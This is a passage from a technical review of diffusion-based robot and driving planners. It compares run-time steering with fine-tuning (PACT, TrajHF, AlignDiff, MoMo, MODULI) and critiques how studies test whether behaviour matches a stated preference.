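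DPDP-ft is faster than DPDP-inf, averaging 2.9 minutes per evaluation run over the nine locomotion tasks, compared with 8.0. With ten denoising steps, DPDP-ft makes ten network passes per action. DPDP-inf makes 57, because each of its ten steps and nine corrections needs three predictions. The ratio of run times is smaller than the ratio of passes because both versions also run the planner and the simulator. These timings are only rough, since DPDP-ft should take about as long as an ordinary sampler with one network, which averaged 5.6 minutes in the same test.

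### Training a policy to imitate its own guidance

Guiding a robot towards safe actions often requires information it lacks while working, such as the exact position of every object. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses that information only during training. Its two-armed robots already have diffusion policies for tasks such as pouring water and stacking blocks. For each task, up to three formulas penalise poking an object with the gripper, misaligning two objects, and holding the gripper at the wrong angle.

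The target is the shared one again, with minus the weighted costs as the reward. Instead of guiding the policy towards it at run time, PACT trains the policy to make the guided prediction by itself:

1. Run the current policy in practice scenes and record its actions.
2. Add noise to these actions and compute the prediction that a guided sampler would make. The cost gradients enter only when very little noise is left.
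3. Train the policy to give that prediction without seeing the costs.
4. Increase the strength of the costs a little and repeat.

The gradual increase was essential. When Wu and colleagues applied the full strength at once, the policy moved into situations it had never learned to handle, and its success rate eventually fell to nearly zero. The training data contain no task reward that could have corrected the policy.

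PACT was tested on four base policies, two of which (RDT-1B and π0.5) are large general-purpose robot models. The table gives averages over seven simulated tasks. A run counts as safe if the robot never pokes, drops or topples an object.

| Base policy | Success before | Success after | Safe runs before | Safe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
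| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Safety and success rose together, presumably because a robot that knocks over a bottle also fails to pour from it. Success rose by an average of 23 percentage points and safety by 21, less than the 30.7% and 31.0% in the paper's abstract. Even after training, with every base policy, more than a third of runs broke a safety rule.

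On a real robot, with 25 trials for each of four tasks, the reported gains were 36.0% in safe runs and 36.8% in task progress. One task, placing a heat sink on a graphics card, requires millimetre precision.

For four of the simulated tasks, Wu and colleagues also compared PACT with other ways to make Diffusion Policy safer. JM2D leaves the policy frozen and acts as a guardrail at run time. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method. Another alternative runs the guided sampler to collect examples and trains a policy to imitate them. These are the averages over the four tasks:

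| Method | Success | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 58% | 36% |
| JM2D, at run time | 76% | 50% |
| PPO | 68% | 42% |
| Imitation of guided runs | 73% | 63% |
| PACT | 86% | 71% |

PACT has the best averages, though imitation of guided runs was safer at stacking blocks (59% against 48%). The result against JM2D is weaker evidence about steering in general, because JM2D works differently from the guidance that PACT imitates. A closer test would control the robot with PACT's own guided sampler and compare the results with those of the policy trained to imitate that sampler.

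PACT adds nothing to the running time, since the trained policy goes through the same denoising steps as before. The four policies take between 50 and 456 milliseconds to generate a stretch of motion. Wu and colleagues did not include JM2D in these timings, so the time saved over that method is unknown. To collect training data, the robot has to try out a policy that is still unsafe, which is harmless in a simulator but could damage real objects such as eggs and graphics cards.

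Users can't adjust a fine-tuned model afterwards, because the strength of each penalty is part of its weights. Someone who wants the robot to be more careful with glasses than with tins has to train the model again.

### Fine-tuning on what drivers did

PACT uses formulas in place of people. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, which learns an "aggressive" driving style from people's driving. Li, Ren and colleagues looked for suitable scenes among moments when a driver had taken over from the automated system, for example because it was too conservative. They then used rules to pick out the frames just before a decisive manoeuvre, such as overtaking a cyclist, and people spot-checked the labels. This produced 3,835 training clips.

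The planner draws eight plans for each scene. A plan's reward depends on how close it comes to the human driver's path, with equal weight on the average distance and the final distance. Training uses GRPO, as in the M-Diffusion Planner, plus a small imitation loss that preserves some of the original behaviour. The reward is therefore based on distance to one recorded drive, although the paper describes people ranking trajectories.

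Five professional annotators then compared plans from the original and the fine-tuned planner without knowing which was which. They judged the fine-tuned planner's plan at least as good a match for the aggressive style in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same clips.

Two features of the test inflate both results. Li and colleagues chose the 199 test clips because the original planner had missed the style on them, so almost any change had a good chance of helping. The "at least as good" measure also counts ties in favour of the fine-tuned planner. If annotators called 30% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, a planner no better than the original would score 65%.

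On ordinary driving clips, the average distance error at the end of a plan fell from 2.66 to 2.28 after reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 3.13. But the error of the best plan in each batch rose from 0.81 to 1.40. Fine-tuning had made the plans more alike, and on the aggressive clips a measure of their variety fell from 0.36 to 0.26. Having less variety to choose from would make it harder to steer the fine-tuned planner by selecting among its plans.

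TrajHF also scored 94.0 on NavSim, a driving benchmark. That score came from choosing among 100 plans sampled from a planner trained without the company's own driving data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the preference fine-tuning. The fine-tuned planner has one style, so a passenger who wants a calmer ride needs different model weights.

### Running time and denoising steps

A steered plan usually takes longer than an unsteered one because it requires more passes through the network. With ten denoising steps, the approximate counts are:

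- 10 passes for a plan without steering
- 20 with classifier-free guidance, at two predictions per step
- 30 with TORA and three objectives
- 40 with Wang and colleagues' repeated sampling at four passes per noise level, plus the work of computing gradients
- 500 to choose the best of 50 plans

Waiting time grows more slowly than these counts because a graphics processor with enough capacity can work on 50 plans or three copies at the same time. But repeated passes must run in sequence, since each starts from the result of the last.

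Fewer denoising steps save time with or without steering. Dong and colleagues measured this for AlignDiff, with the same measure of how well the robot matched its settings that they used elsewhere:

| Denoising steps | Seconds per action | Match with the settings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.621 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.587 |

Cutting the steps from ten to five halved the planning time with hardly any loss, and the decline became noticeable only at three steps. The timings are as expected, but the match figures need caution. Dong and colleagues say this test used the walker, but in their main results 0.628 is the hopper's figure and 0.621 is the walker's. Both figures have the same error margins there as here, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong place.

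At 0.145 seconds per action, a robot can replan about seven times a second. The number of denoising steps alone doesn't predict the time per action across different networks. Among the policies in PACT, RDT-1B takes 179 milliseconds for five steps, while 3D Diffusion Policy takes 50 milliseconds for ten. Cutting steps also gives steering fewer chances to change the action, so each adjustment has to be larger, and a reduced step count that works without steering has to be tested again with it.

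### When fine-tuning pays for itself

The extra time per plan adds up, whereas fine-tuning is a single expense. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that fine-tuning takes 18,000 seconds of computing, or five hours, and steering adds 0.05 seconds to every plan. The costs are equal after

18,000 / 0.05 = 360,000 plans

A car that makes ten plans a second reaches the break-even point of 360,000 plans after ten hours of driving. For a passenger who travels for an hour a day, that takes ten days if the preference stays the same. If the preference changes every day, the car makes only 36,000 plans between rounds of fine-tuning, and steering costs a tenth as much as fine-tuning. A fleet of 100 cars with one shared preference breaks even after each car has driven for six minutes.

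The calculation leaves out collecting and labelling data and testing the new weights, which may cost more than the computing. It also counts a second of computing in a data centre as equal to a second in the car. At ten plans a second, the car has 0.1 seconds for each plan, and steering takes 0.05 of them. If the planner already needs 0.08 seconds, the total is 0.13 seconds, so this form of steering is too slow no matter how rarely the passenger uses it.

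### Choosing between them, and combining them

Fine-tuning suits preferences that many users share and rarely change, especially when the agent has little time to plan or lacks the sensors needed for a rating. A rule against poking objects is a good candidate. Steering is better for preferences that differ between people or from day to day. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (2026) gives the example of a dishwasher-loading robot. A cautious owner wants the dishes far apart to prevent breakage, while another wants to fit in as many as possible, though both use the same policy.

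Steering is weaker when the wanted behaviour is new to the policy. Du and Song steered a publicly available robot policy that had been trained only to arrange mugs. With steering, the robot picked the requested red cup 80% of the time, although it normally picked a closer grey one. Steering it towards a computer mouse doubled how often it touched the mouse, but it still chose the mug more often.

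A short round of fine-tuning can supply what steering alone lacks. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) combines two minutes of LoRA training with steering towards a human demonstration, and reports that the combination is faster and more robust than either part alone. Few studies compare both approaches and their combination on the same task. Such short training also breaks even quickly. If steering adds 0.05 seconds per plan, the added time equals the 120 seconds of training after 2,400 plans, or four minutes of driving at ten plans per second.

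These combinations can use people's feedback in different ways. In *PrefPI* (2026), the user watches a batch of the robot's own attempts and selects the better ones. The method then models the selected attempts, guides the policy towards them and repeats the cycle, which can change the behaviour more than a single round of steering would. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) keeps the policy frozen and trains only a rating function, using pairs of the action the robot was about to take and a person's correction. The gradient of this function then steers the policy.

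Another natural division is to fine-tune for safety and steer for style. Steering after fine-tuning is risky because fine-tuning makes unsafe plans rare but doesn't remove them, and steering can make them common again. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of cutting in front of another car from 20% to 1%, and a passenger in a hurry then steers with a rating that puts cutting in 5 points above the alternative. With β = 1, the shared target multiplies the odds of cutting in by e⁵, or about 148, and the car cuts in 60% of the time. Without the safety training it would do so 97% of the time, so the training helps, but far less than a designer would expect from the 1% figure. A designer who combines the two therefore has to test safety with steering switched on, and check the finished plan against any rule that must always hold.

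## Tests of whether behaviour follows the stated preference

A passenger turns the speed setting down from 0.7 to 0.3, and the car slows slightly. It also takes a longer route, because the planner learned "slow" from drivers who avoided the motorway. Whether the planner did what the passenger asked depends on four separate questions:

- Did the behaviour move in the right direction?
- Did it move by the right amount?
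- Did everything else stay the same?
- Was this what the person meant?

It is easy to confuse whether behaviour changes in the requested direction with whether it changes by the requested amount. Suppose a robot gets speed settings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and its measured speeds on the same scale are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The order is right, so Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists and runs from −1 to 1, is 1. But the errors are 0.35, 0 and 0.35, an average of 0.23, and a user who moved the setting across most of its range would barely notice a change. Conversely, if settings of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 produce speeds of 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50, the average error is only 0.03 but the correlation is −1.

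Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, distinguish miscalibration, where a requested trait changes by the wrong amount, from side effects, where other traits change too. They treat behaviour as a point in a space with one axis per trait. They tested language models that rewrite text, but the axes could also be the attributes in AlignDiff, the planner that takes attribute levels between 0 and 1 as an input. If a robot walks with a speed of 0.3 and a torso height of 0.5, the user might ask for a speed of 0.7 with the height unchanged. Suppose the robot ends up at a speed of 0.6 and a height of 0.3. The miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in speed, a quarter of the requested change of 0.4. The height also drops by 0.2, which a test that measured only speed would miss. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, so the side effect is 0.2/0.36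 = 0.55 on their scale, where 0 means no side effects.

In the text-rewriting tests, miscalibration fell from 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.46 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects stayed large, with a median of 0.72 for even the best Llama model. Drawing many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but required many extra samples. These results don't transfer directly to robots, but they show that a system can get better at making the requested amount of change while still changing things nobody asked it to change.

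### Why a large hypervolume is not enough

Hypervolume does not depend on which preference weights produced each outcome. With the car's plans A, B and C, a planner that picked a plan at random for each passenger would soon reach the full hypervolume of 48, and one that always picked B would still reach 36.

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, ran this kind of check on agents that play games. One agent took preference weights as an input. A second had the same training without seeing the weights, and a third was ordinary PPO, trained on a single reward. They ran the agents with 30 evenly spaced weightings of three objectives and computed a rank correlation between each weight and the return for its objective. (The MOBA is a team battle game.)

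| Game | Hypervolume: PPO | Weights hidden | Weights as input | Correlations, weights as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

In two of the three games, an agent that users cannot steer has the largest hypervolume. In the MOBA game, this agent is PPO, with a hypervolume of 1.33. Returns are scaled to between 0 and 1 and the reference point is 0.1 below the worst return, so the largest possible hypervolume for three objectives is 1.1³ = 1.331. PPO therefore came close to the best return on all three objectives at once. A user would probably have been better off with PPO whatever their weights, but its hypervolume is not evidence that it responds to those weights.

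The separate correlations also show faults that an average would hide. In Snake, giving more weight to the objective concerning corpses lowered its return (correlation −0.66), while another objective followed its weight almost perfectly (0.96). The mean correlation across the three objectives is 0.05. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the cause is a badly designed reward.

With three or more objectives, even a perfect planner can have a correlation below 1 between an objective's weight and its score. Suppose a motorway trip scores 9 for speed, 1 for energy saving and 8 for comfort, and a back-road trip scores 3, 9 and 5. A passenger whose weights, in the same order, are 0.3, 0 and 0.7 should get the motorway (8.3 against 4.4). A passenger with weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 should get the back road (6.6 against 4.2), which is slower even though this passenger puts more weight on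 speed. This can't happen with only two objectives, as in most of the D4MORL tasks, because raising one weight lowers the other.

Only some versions of expected utility can detect a planner that ignores the weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe a version that scores each preference by the best outcome in the set, which assumes that the agent always picks that outcome. This version would give a perfect score to the faulty planner that swaps A and C between the late and the relaxed passenger. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which concerns steerable humanoid robots, uses a stricter version that scores the outcome each preference actually produced, averaged over 50 sets of weights.

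The hypervolumes of TORA and MODULI therefore show that some of the 501 settings produced good compromises, but not whether a weight of 0.8 on speed produced the compromise that suits that weight.

### AlignDiff by its own measure

Dong and colleagues compared each setting with the behaviour it produced. In each trial, they randomly drew a starting state, target levels and a mask, then ran the robot. They used the attribute model to rate the resulting motion and averaged the absolute difference from the target over the requested attributes. They then plotted the share of trials below each error threshold and reported the area under the curve, where a larger area means the behaviour matched the targets more closely.

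The AlignDiff paper compares its method with three others that received the same settings: a network that imitates recorded actions, a transformer that predicts the next action from recent history, and an offline reinforcement learning method whose reward came from the attribute model. All four used the same attribute model. Each was trained once on labels from people and once on labels from a script that read speed or height from the simulator.

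| Labels and robot | Imitation | Transformer | Reinforcement learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, hopper | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.408 | 0.628 |
| Scripted, walker | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.445 | 0.621 |
| Scripted, humanoid | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.327 |
| Human, hopper | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Human, walker | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.597 |
| Human, humanoid | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.313 |

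AlignDiff has the largest area in every row, averaging 0.525 for scripted labels and 0.465 for human ones, against 0.388 and 0.333 for the best baseline. For the hopper with scripted labels, Dong and colleagues report an error below 0.1 in about 90% of trials and below 0.02 in about 10%. Both thresholds are well below the error of 0.23 in the example above.

The result held up reasonably well with noisier or scarcer data. AlignDiff's area for the walker fell from 0.634 to 0.559 when random motion made up a fifth of the recordings, and to 0.384 when it made up half, still above the best baseline's 0.305. Cutting the hopper's comparisons from 10,000 to 2,000 barely changed the area (0.628 to 0.621), but cutting them to 500 lowered it to 0.526.

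A weakness of this test is that the same attribute model selects AlignDiff's plans and scores the outcome, so a plan that benefits from the model's mistakes scores well. The baselines also learned from this model, but none of them uses it to choose among plans at run time. The random masks also make it hard to tell different kinds of error apart. If a trial requests both speed and height, its score combines unwanted changes in height with errors in the size of requested changes. Height is not scored at all when only speed is requested.

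### Clips that people put in order

The human test avoids this circularity. Dong and colleagues set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, recorded five seconds of motion at each level and shuffled the clips. People then matched the clips to the three levels, or answered "None" if they couldn't place one. In total, 424 people filled in 2,160 questionnaires. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

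| Labels and robot | Imitation | Transformer | Reinforcement learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, hopper | 0.0 | 32.8 | 15.6 | 95.2 |
| Human, walker | 4.8 | 2.6 | 59.0 | 93.8 |
| Human, humanoid | 21.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 66.1 |
| Human, average | 8.9 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 85.0 |
| Scripted, hopper | 0.7 | 80.9 | 36.2 | 85.5 |
| Scripted, walker | 5.9 | 9.7 | 49.5 | 70.2 |
| Scripted, humanoid | 19.9 | 19.9 | 4.0 | 66.0 |
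| Scripted, average | 8.8 | 36.8 | 29.9 | 73.9 |

(The averages here are means of the rows above them. Three of the baseline averages in the paper differ from those means by about two points, but AlignDiff's are correct.)

AlignDiff has a large lead on average, but with scripted labels the transformer came within five points of it on the hopper. Many of the baseline results are also below the one-in-six chance of ordering three clips correctly at random. This is probably because viewers could choose "None" instead of ranking the clips, as an honest viewer would if the robot moved in much the same way at all three levels.

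With AlignDiff, scripted labels gave a larger area than human labels (0.525 against 0.465), but human labels gave more accurate sorting (85% against 74%). Dong and colleagues attribute the larger area to the script's consistency and the better sorting to an intuition that scripts lack. The areas aren't strictly comparable, however, because each set of labels was used to train a separate attribute model with its own scale. People judged both versions in the sorting test, so it is the better guide to what a user would notice. Human labels gave better sorting on the hopper and the walker, while the two kinds of label did equally well on the humanoid.

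People could also recognise different levels of "humanness", for which no script exists. Their accuracy was 93% for the walker and 73% for the humanoid.

Sorting three widely spaced levels mainly tests whether behaviour changes in the requested direction. A robot that moved at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 when asked for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would probably pass. The viewers also hadn't requested the behaviour themselves and only judged whether the clips showed more or less of a named trait, so the test doesn't show that a person who wanted a brisk walk got the one they had in mind.

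### Speeds and heights in the simulator

The simulator measures speed and torso height directly, so Dong and colleagues plotted the requested level of each against the value the walker reached, and compared the plot with the recorded motions. AlignDiff covered the recorded range and filled gaps between clusters of recordings, producing intermediate speeds and heights that the data lacked.

In a further test, the targets changed every 200 steps while the robot was walking. Over 800 steps, the requested speed went from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.3875, and the requested torso height went from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.7 and then 0.35. AlignDiff followed the changes quickly and accurately, while the baselines moved in the right direction but missed the target values.

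These measurements don't depend on the attribute model's rating of the finished motion, but the target values still depend on the model, because Dong and colleagues used recordings it had labelled to work out what speed "0.75" stands for. But where the crowd workers saw a difference between two clips, their answers matched the simulator 97% of the time for speed and 98% for torso height, so the labels behind that scale were sound for these two attributes.

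In this run, a user controlled the robot's speed by typing instructions into AlignDiff's language interface. A request to go faster moves the speed level halfway to 1, and a request to go slower halves it. Two requests for more speed take the robot from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875. (Halving 0.875 gives 0.4375, but the paper lists 0.3875, so one of the two figures must be a mistake.) The rule, not the user, sets the size of each change. The robot reached the requested level accurately, but nobody checked whether 0.75 matched the speed increase the user wanted.

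De las Heras Molins and colleagues tried a similar switch in Tetris. Halfway through a game, they moved all the weight to rotating pieces, and the agent rotated pieces much more often. It reacted after a short delay because its network carries a memory of earlier moves.

### MoMo's risk dial

Syed and colleagues tested MoMo, the planner with a risk level between 0 (most cautious) and 1, by varying the risk level while keeping the start and goal fixed. They added up the costs of each plan's waypoints, which are higher near obstacles, and correlated the average total with the risk level. The baselines add the risk level to the robot's state as one more number. The table compares MoMo with the baseline that had the highest correlation in each environment, and the last two columns show how much the cost rose between risk levels 0 and 1.

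| Environment | Correlation: MoMo | Best baseline | Rise in cost: MoMo | Same baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, four obstacles | 0.99 | 0.77 | 9.37 | 4.94 |
| Point robot, smooth cost map | 0.99 | 0.85 | 2.36 | 1.34 |
| Point robot, indoor scene | 0.91 | 0.96 | 7.29 | 15.71 |
| Drone | 0.87 | 0.80 | 3.42 | 3.07 |
| Ant, indoor scene | 0.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 2.19 |
| Robot arm | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

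MoMo responds in the right direction everywhere, though less regularly for the Ant, a four-legged robot with 29 numbers in its state, than for the simple point robots. On the Ant, a baseline had a higher correlation than MoMo, 0.87 against 0.82. But the baseline's waypoints were much further from those of recorded trips than the waypoints of a planner that takes no risk level. A plan can follow the requested risk level properly and still be poor, so a response curve needs to be read alongside a measure of plan quality.

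A correlation can be strong even when behaviour barely changes. With four obstacles, another baseline had a correlation of −0.95, which is in the wrong direction, but its cost changed by only 0.01 across the full range of preference settings.

These tests don't show whether behaviour changes by the right amount. The dial's scale is based on the average cost of the worst tenth of a trip, whereas the test adds up the cost of all the waypoints, and the two measures can rank plans differently. For example, a plan with one waypoint that costs 5 and eleven that cost nothing has a lower total than a plan with twelve waypoints that cost 0.5 each (5 versus 6), but its worst waypoint costs ten times as much. To check the amount, a tester would request 0.3 and compare it with the label calculated for the resulting trip.

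Syed and colleagues also measured planned waypoints rather than completed runs, and a path between two safe waypoints can clip the corner of an obstacle. The risk label for the arm was instead the greatest height its gripper reached, so the arm's 1.00 concerns clearance above a gate rather than the worst-tenth average.

### Changes that nobody requested

Side effects are hard to define for driving styles. *PersonaDrive* (2026) steers a simulated car by retrieving examples of human driving in the requested style. Average speed was 19.8% higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one, acceleration was 24.9% higher, and comfort was 15.7% lower. With SimLingo, a driving model that received the style as a prompt, speed rose by only 6.2% and acceleration showed no clear order across styles. Both systems pass a test of whether speed changes in the requested direction, but SimLingo's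 change might be too small for a passenger to notice.

Neither figure is correct, since nobody had stated how much faster an aggressive car should be. *PersonaDrive* treats the loss of comfort as an expected part of the style, but for a passenger who is late and has a cake on the back seat, it is an unwanted side effect. A tester cannot count unwanted changes until someone states which qualities should stay the same.

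This could be done with existing planners. A user of AlignDiff could request the current level of every attribute except one, and a tester could report the two parts of the error separately, as Chang and colleagues do for text. The test is harder with preference weights, because any request for more speed includes some loss on the other objectives.

A change can also go beyond the request because the robot infers the request's purpose. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to edit the list of things a robot takes into account. When a person tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, the method adds the laptop to the list, widens the entry to all electronics and removes entries that no longer matter. This suits an owner who wants all electronics protected, but an owner who meant only the laptop will see the robot make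 unnecessary detours around other devices, such as a calculator. Both owners could give the same instruction, so only the owner can tell which behaviour is right.

### What people were asked to judge

Several newer studies involve people but do not test whether a person got what they wanted. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at pictures of rooms and described how fast, how directly and how far from people a robot should move there. Language models turned the descriptions into rules and preference weights, and the participants rated the results favourably. The robot did not act on those weights during the study, and its behaviour was measured in a separate experiment. The participants therefore judged only the step from words to settings. AlignDiff's viewers judged the next step, from settings to motion. If each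 step succeeded 85% of the time and the failures were independent, both would succeed only about 72% of the time.

For *Drive My Way* (2026), five people watched conservative and aggressive drives and rated from 0 to 10 how well each matched its instruction. Two of the five repeatedly gave the conservative drive in a pair the higher mark, while the other three repeatedly favoured the aggressive one. For one pair, the first rater gave the conservative drive 9.0 and the aggressive drive 7.8, while the second gave them 8.1 and 9.2. Such steady differences between people would be surprising if the ratings measured only the match with the instruction. The raters may have been marking the ride they would have liked, or they may have different ideas of what "aggressive" looks like. With five raters, the average depends heavily on who they are.

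Some papers rely on plausibility alone. *STAGE* (2026) finds that higher style values make a simulated car drive faster and overtake more, and concludes that this matches people's understanding of aggressive driving. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is simulated trajectories. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for household robots with personal preferences, had 15 people rate whether its preferences were plausible and its demonstrations humanlike. It states that these ratings don't replace larger or longer studies with real robots.

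Reward functions are a doubtful substitute for such studies. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of robot motions, with the total reward of each shown on the screen as a tiebreaker. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most of them chose the lower-reward motion, because a high-reward motion can look clumsy or roundabout. It is unclear how often this happened, and the displayed rewards may have swayed the volunteers in other comparisons. Still, TORA's training labels and the main tests of the preference latent embedding relied on programs that always choose the option with the higher reward. Such a program would have chosen the other motion in those cases.

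The most direct test would have one person state a preference, watch the agent act on it and judge the result. The walker test of the preference latent embedding, which involved three people, comes closest. In most other studies, researchers did at least one of these steps themselves or used a formula for it.

| Study | Source of the preference | Evidence that behaviour followed it |
|---|---|---|
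| Dong and colleagues, AlignDiff | Crowd workers compared the traits; researchers chose the levels | 424 people sorted clips; the simulator measured speed and height |
| Ng and colleagues, main tests | A program that preferred the higher reward | Reward earned |
| Ng and colleagues, last test | Three people | Their own choice among the resulting motions |
| Wang and colleagues, robot steering | People who clicked, sketched or pushed | Whether the robot did what the input indicated |
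| Lin and colleagues, TREBI | Advertisers who set their own targets | Share of cases that missed the target |
| Li and colleagues, TORA | Researchers' weights on reward functions | Hypervolume, reward and cost |
| Yuan and colleagues, MODULI | Researchers' weights on reward functions | Hypervolume and sparsity |
| An and Zhou, DPDP | A policy trained on predicted reward | Benchmark results |
| Syed and colleagues, MoMo | Researchers' risk levels and a cost formula | Cost of planned waypoints |
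| de las Heras Molins and colleagues | Researchers' weights on game rewards | Rank correlation for each objective |
| Fan and colleagues, M-Diffusion Planner | Requests with a known strategy; reward formulas | Choice of strategy and driving behaviour, in separate tests |
| Pei and colleagues, SDD | Style labels from rules and a vision-language model | Driving benchmarks |
| Li, Ren and colleagues, TrajHF | Drivers who had taken over the wheel | Five annotators compared plans |
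| *Drive My Way* | Written style instructions | Five people's ratings |
| *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* | Participants' own descriptions | Their ratings of rules and explanations, without a robot run |

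## Preferences missing from the training data and plans that fail in execution

Most tests so far have used preferences that the training data covered well. Ordinary driving logs, however, may come from people who all balanced speed and energy in much the same way. A passenger who cares only about speed then has an out-of-distribution preference, meaning one unlike anything in the planner's training data. Even when the planner finds a suitable plan, the car may not carry it out.

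### Removing preferences from the data

Yuan and colleagues built incomplete datasets for MODULI, their planner that takes preference weights as an input, by deleting 30% of the trips in each D4MORL dataset. They sorted the trips by their first weight and removed them in two ways:

- **Shattered.** They picked three evenly spaced points in the sorted list and deleted a tenth of all trips around each. This leaves three holes inside the range of weights.
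- **Narrow.** They deleted 15% of the trips from each end. If the weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the remaining ones would run from 0.15 to 0.85.

The first dataset tests whether a planner can fill in behaviour between known preferences, and the second whether it can go beyond them.

The older networks handled missing preferences badly. On the expert walker data with holes, the imitation network BC(P) earned very little reward at the missing weights. MORvS(P), the simpler of the two PEDA networks, did better, but most of its results did not match the weights, and its Pareto front had gaps. The failure of a diffusion planner without further help is harder to notice. Yuan and colleagues found that it tends to produce the trajectory for the closest recorded preference, so a passenger who asks for a speed weight of 0.95 gets the ride meant for 0.85.

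To measure such failures, they introduced return deviation. A network R(w), trained on the Pareto front of the complete expert data, predicts the best returns for any weights w. For n missing preferences, where the planner earned returns O_1 to O_n, the measure is

(1/n) · Σ ‖O_j − R(w_j)‖²

If the late passenger should get plan A, with returns of (9, 2), but the planner delivers plan B, with returns of (6, 6), the deviation is 3² + 4² = 25. If it delivered plan C, with returns of (2, 9), the deviation would be 7² + 7² = 98. Unlike hypervolume, this measure pairs each outcome with the weights that produced it, so it detects when a planner gives passengers the wrong plans.

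The published values are probably plain distances rather than squared ones. BC(P) has a deviation of 1,720 on the walker data with holes. If that were a squared distance, the typical miss would be about 41, which is very small next to walker returns in the thousands and would not fit the collapse in the plots.

### Extrapolating with a slider

MODULI's remedy is the slider, a second network with the same structure as the planner. It learns how the planner's noise prediction changes as the weights change. Training takes place after the planner is finished and frozen:

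1. Take a recorded trip with weights w and add noise to it.
2. Draw a small shift Δ, at most 0.001, and get the planner's noise predictions for w + Δ and w − Δ.
3. Divide the difference between the predictions by 2Δ, and train the slider to output the result.

The slider therefore estimates a slope. At run time, the system looks up the recorded weights w_0 closest to the request and extends the slope from there:

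ε̂ = ε_θ(τ_k, w_0) + (w − w_0) · ε_slider(τ_k, w_0)

The paper's pseudocode differs from this formula. It moves the planner's own input from w_0 towards w over the ten denoising steps and adds only a tenth of the slider's correction at each step. Anyone reproducing the method would have to check which version the code uses.

Extending a slope works if behaviour keeps changing in the same way beyond the data. Suppose the planned speed rises by 1 m/s for every 0.1 of speed weight and reaches 13.5 m/s at 0.85, the last recorded weight. Extending the slope to 0.95 gives 14.5 m/s, which is impossible if the car's top speed is 14 m/s.

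The opposite problem arises when the best plan changes abruptly. Plan B is the car's best plan for speed weights between 0.43 and 0.57, and plan A is best above that. If the recordings stop at 0.5, small shifts around that weight leave the best plan unchanged, so the slope does not indicate that the best plan later switches to A.

D4MORL also has such steps, but they are smaller. About 70 policies produced the ant's trips, so each covers 0.014 of the range on average. The slider compares weights at most 0.002 apart, so most comparisons fall within the range of a single policy. Much of what the slider learns must therefore come from how the planner smooths over the steps. The network's activation function also matters. With the common ReLU function, predictions for missing preferences quickly diverged, and Yuan and colleagues used a smoother function instead.

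### Results on the incomplete data

The table gives return deviations, where lower is better. "Best baseline" is the best of BC(P) and the two PEDA networks, chosen separately for each entry. Values are in hundreds for the swimmer and thousands for the other tasks.

| Dataset | Shattered: best baseline | MODULI | Narrow: best baseline | MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, amateur | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
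| Half-cheetah, amateur | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Hopper, amateur | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| Swimmer, amateur | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Walker, amateur | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.77 | 0.97 |
| Hopper with 3 objectives, amateur | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 1.84 |
| Ant, expert | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 2.42 |
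| Swimmer, expert | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Walker, expert | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| Hopper with 3 objectives, expert | 1.60 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 2.38 |

MODULI has the lowest deviation on all twelve Shattered datasets but on only eight of the Narrow ones, with MORvS(P) beating it on the other four. Going beyond the recorded preferences is evidently harder than filling gaps between them. Yuan and colleagues write in one place that MODULI extends the front slightly on Narrow data, and in another that the slider extends it significantly on the hopper.

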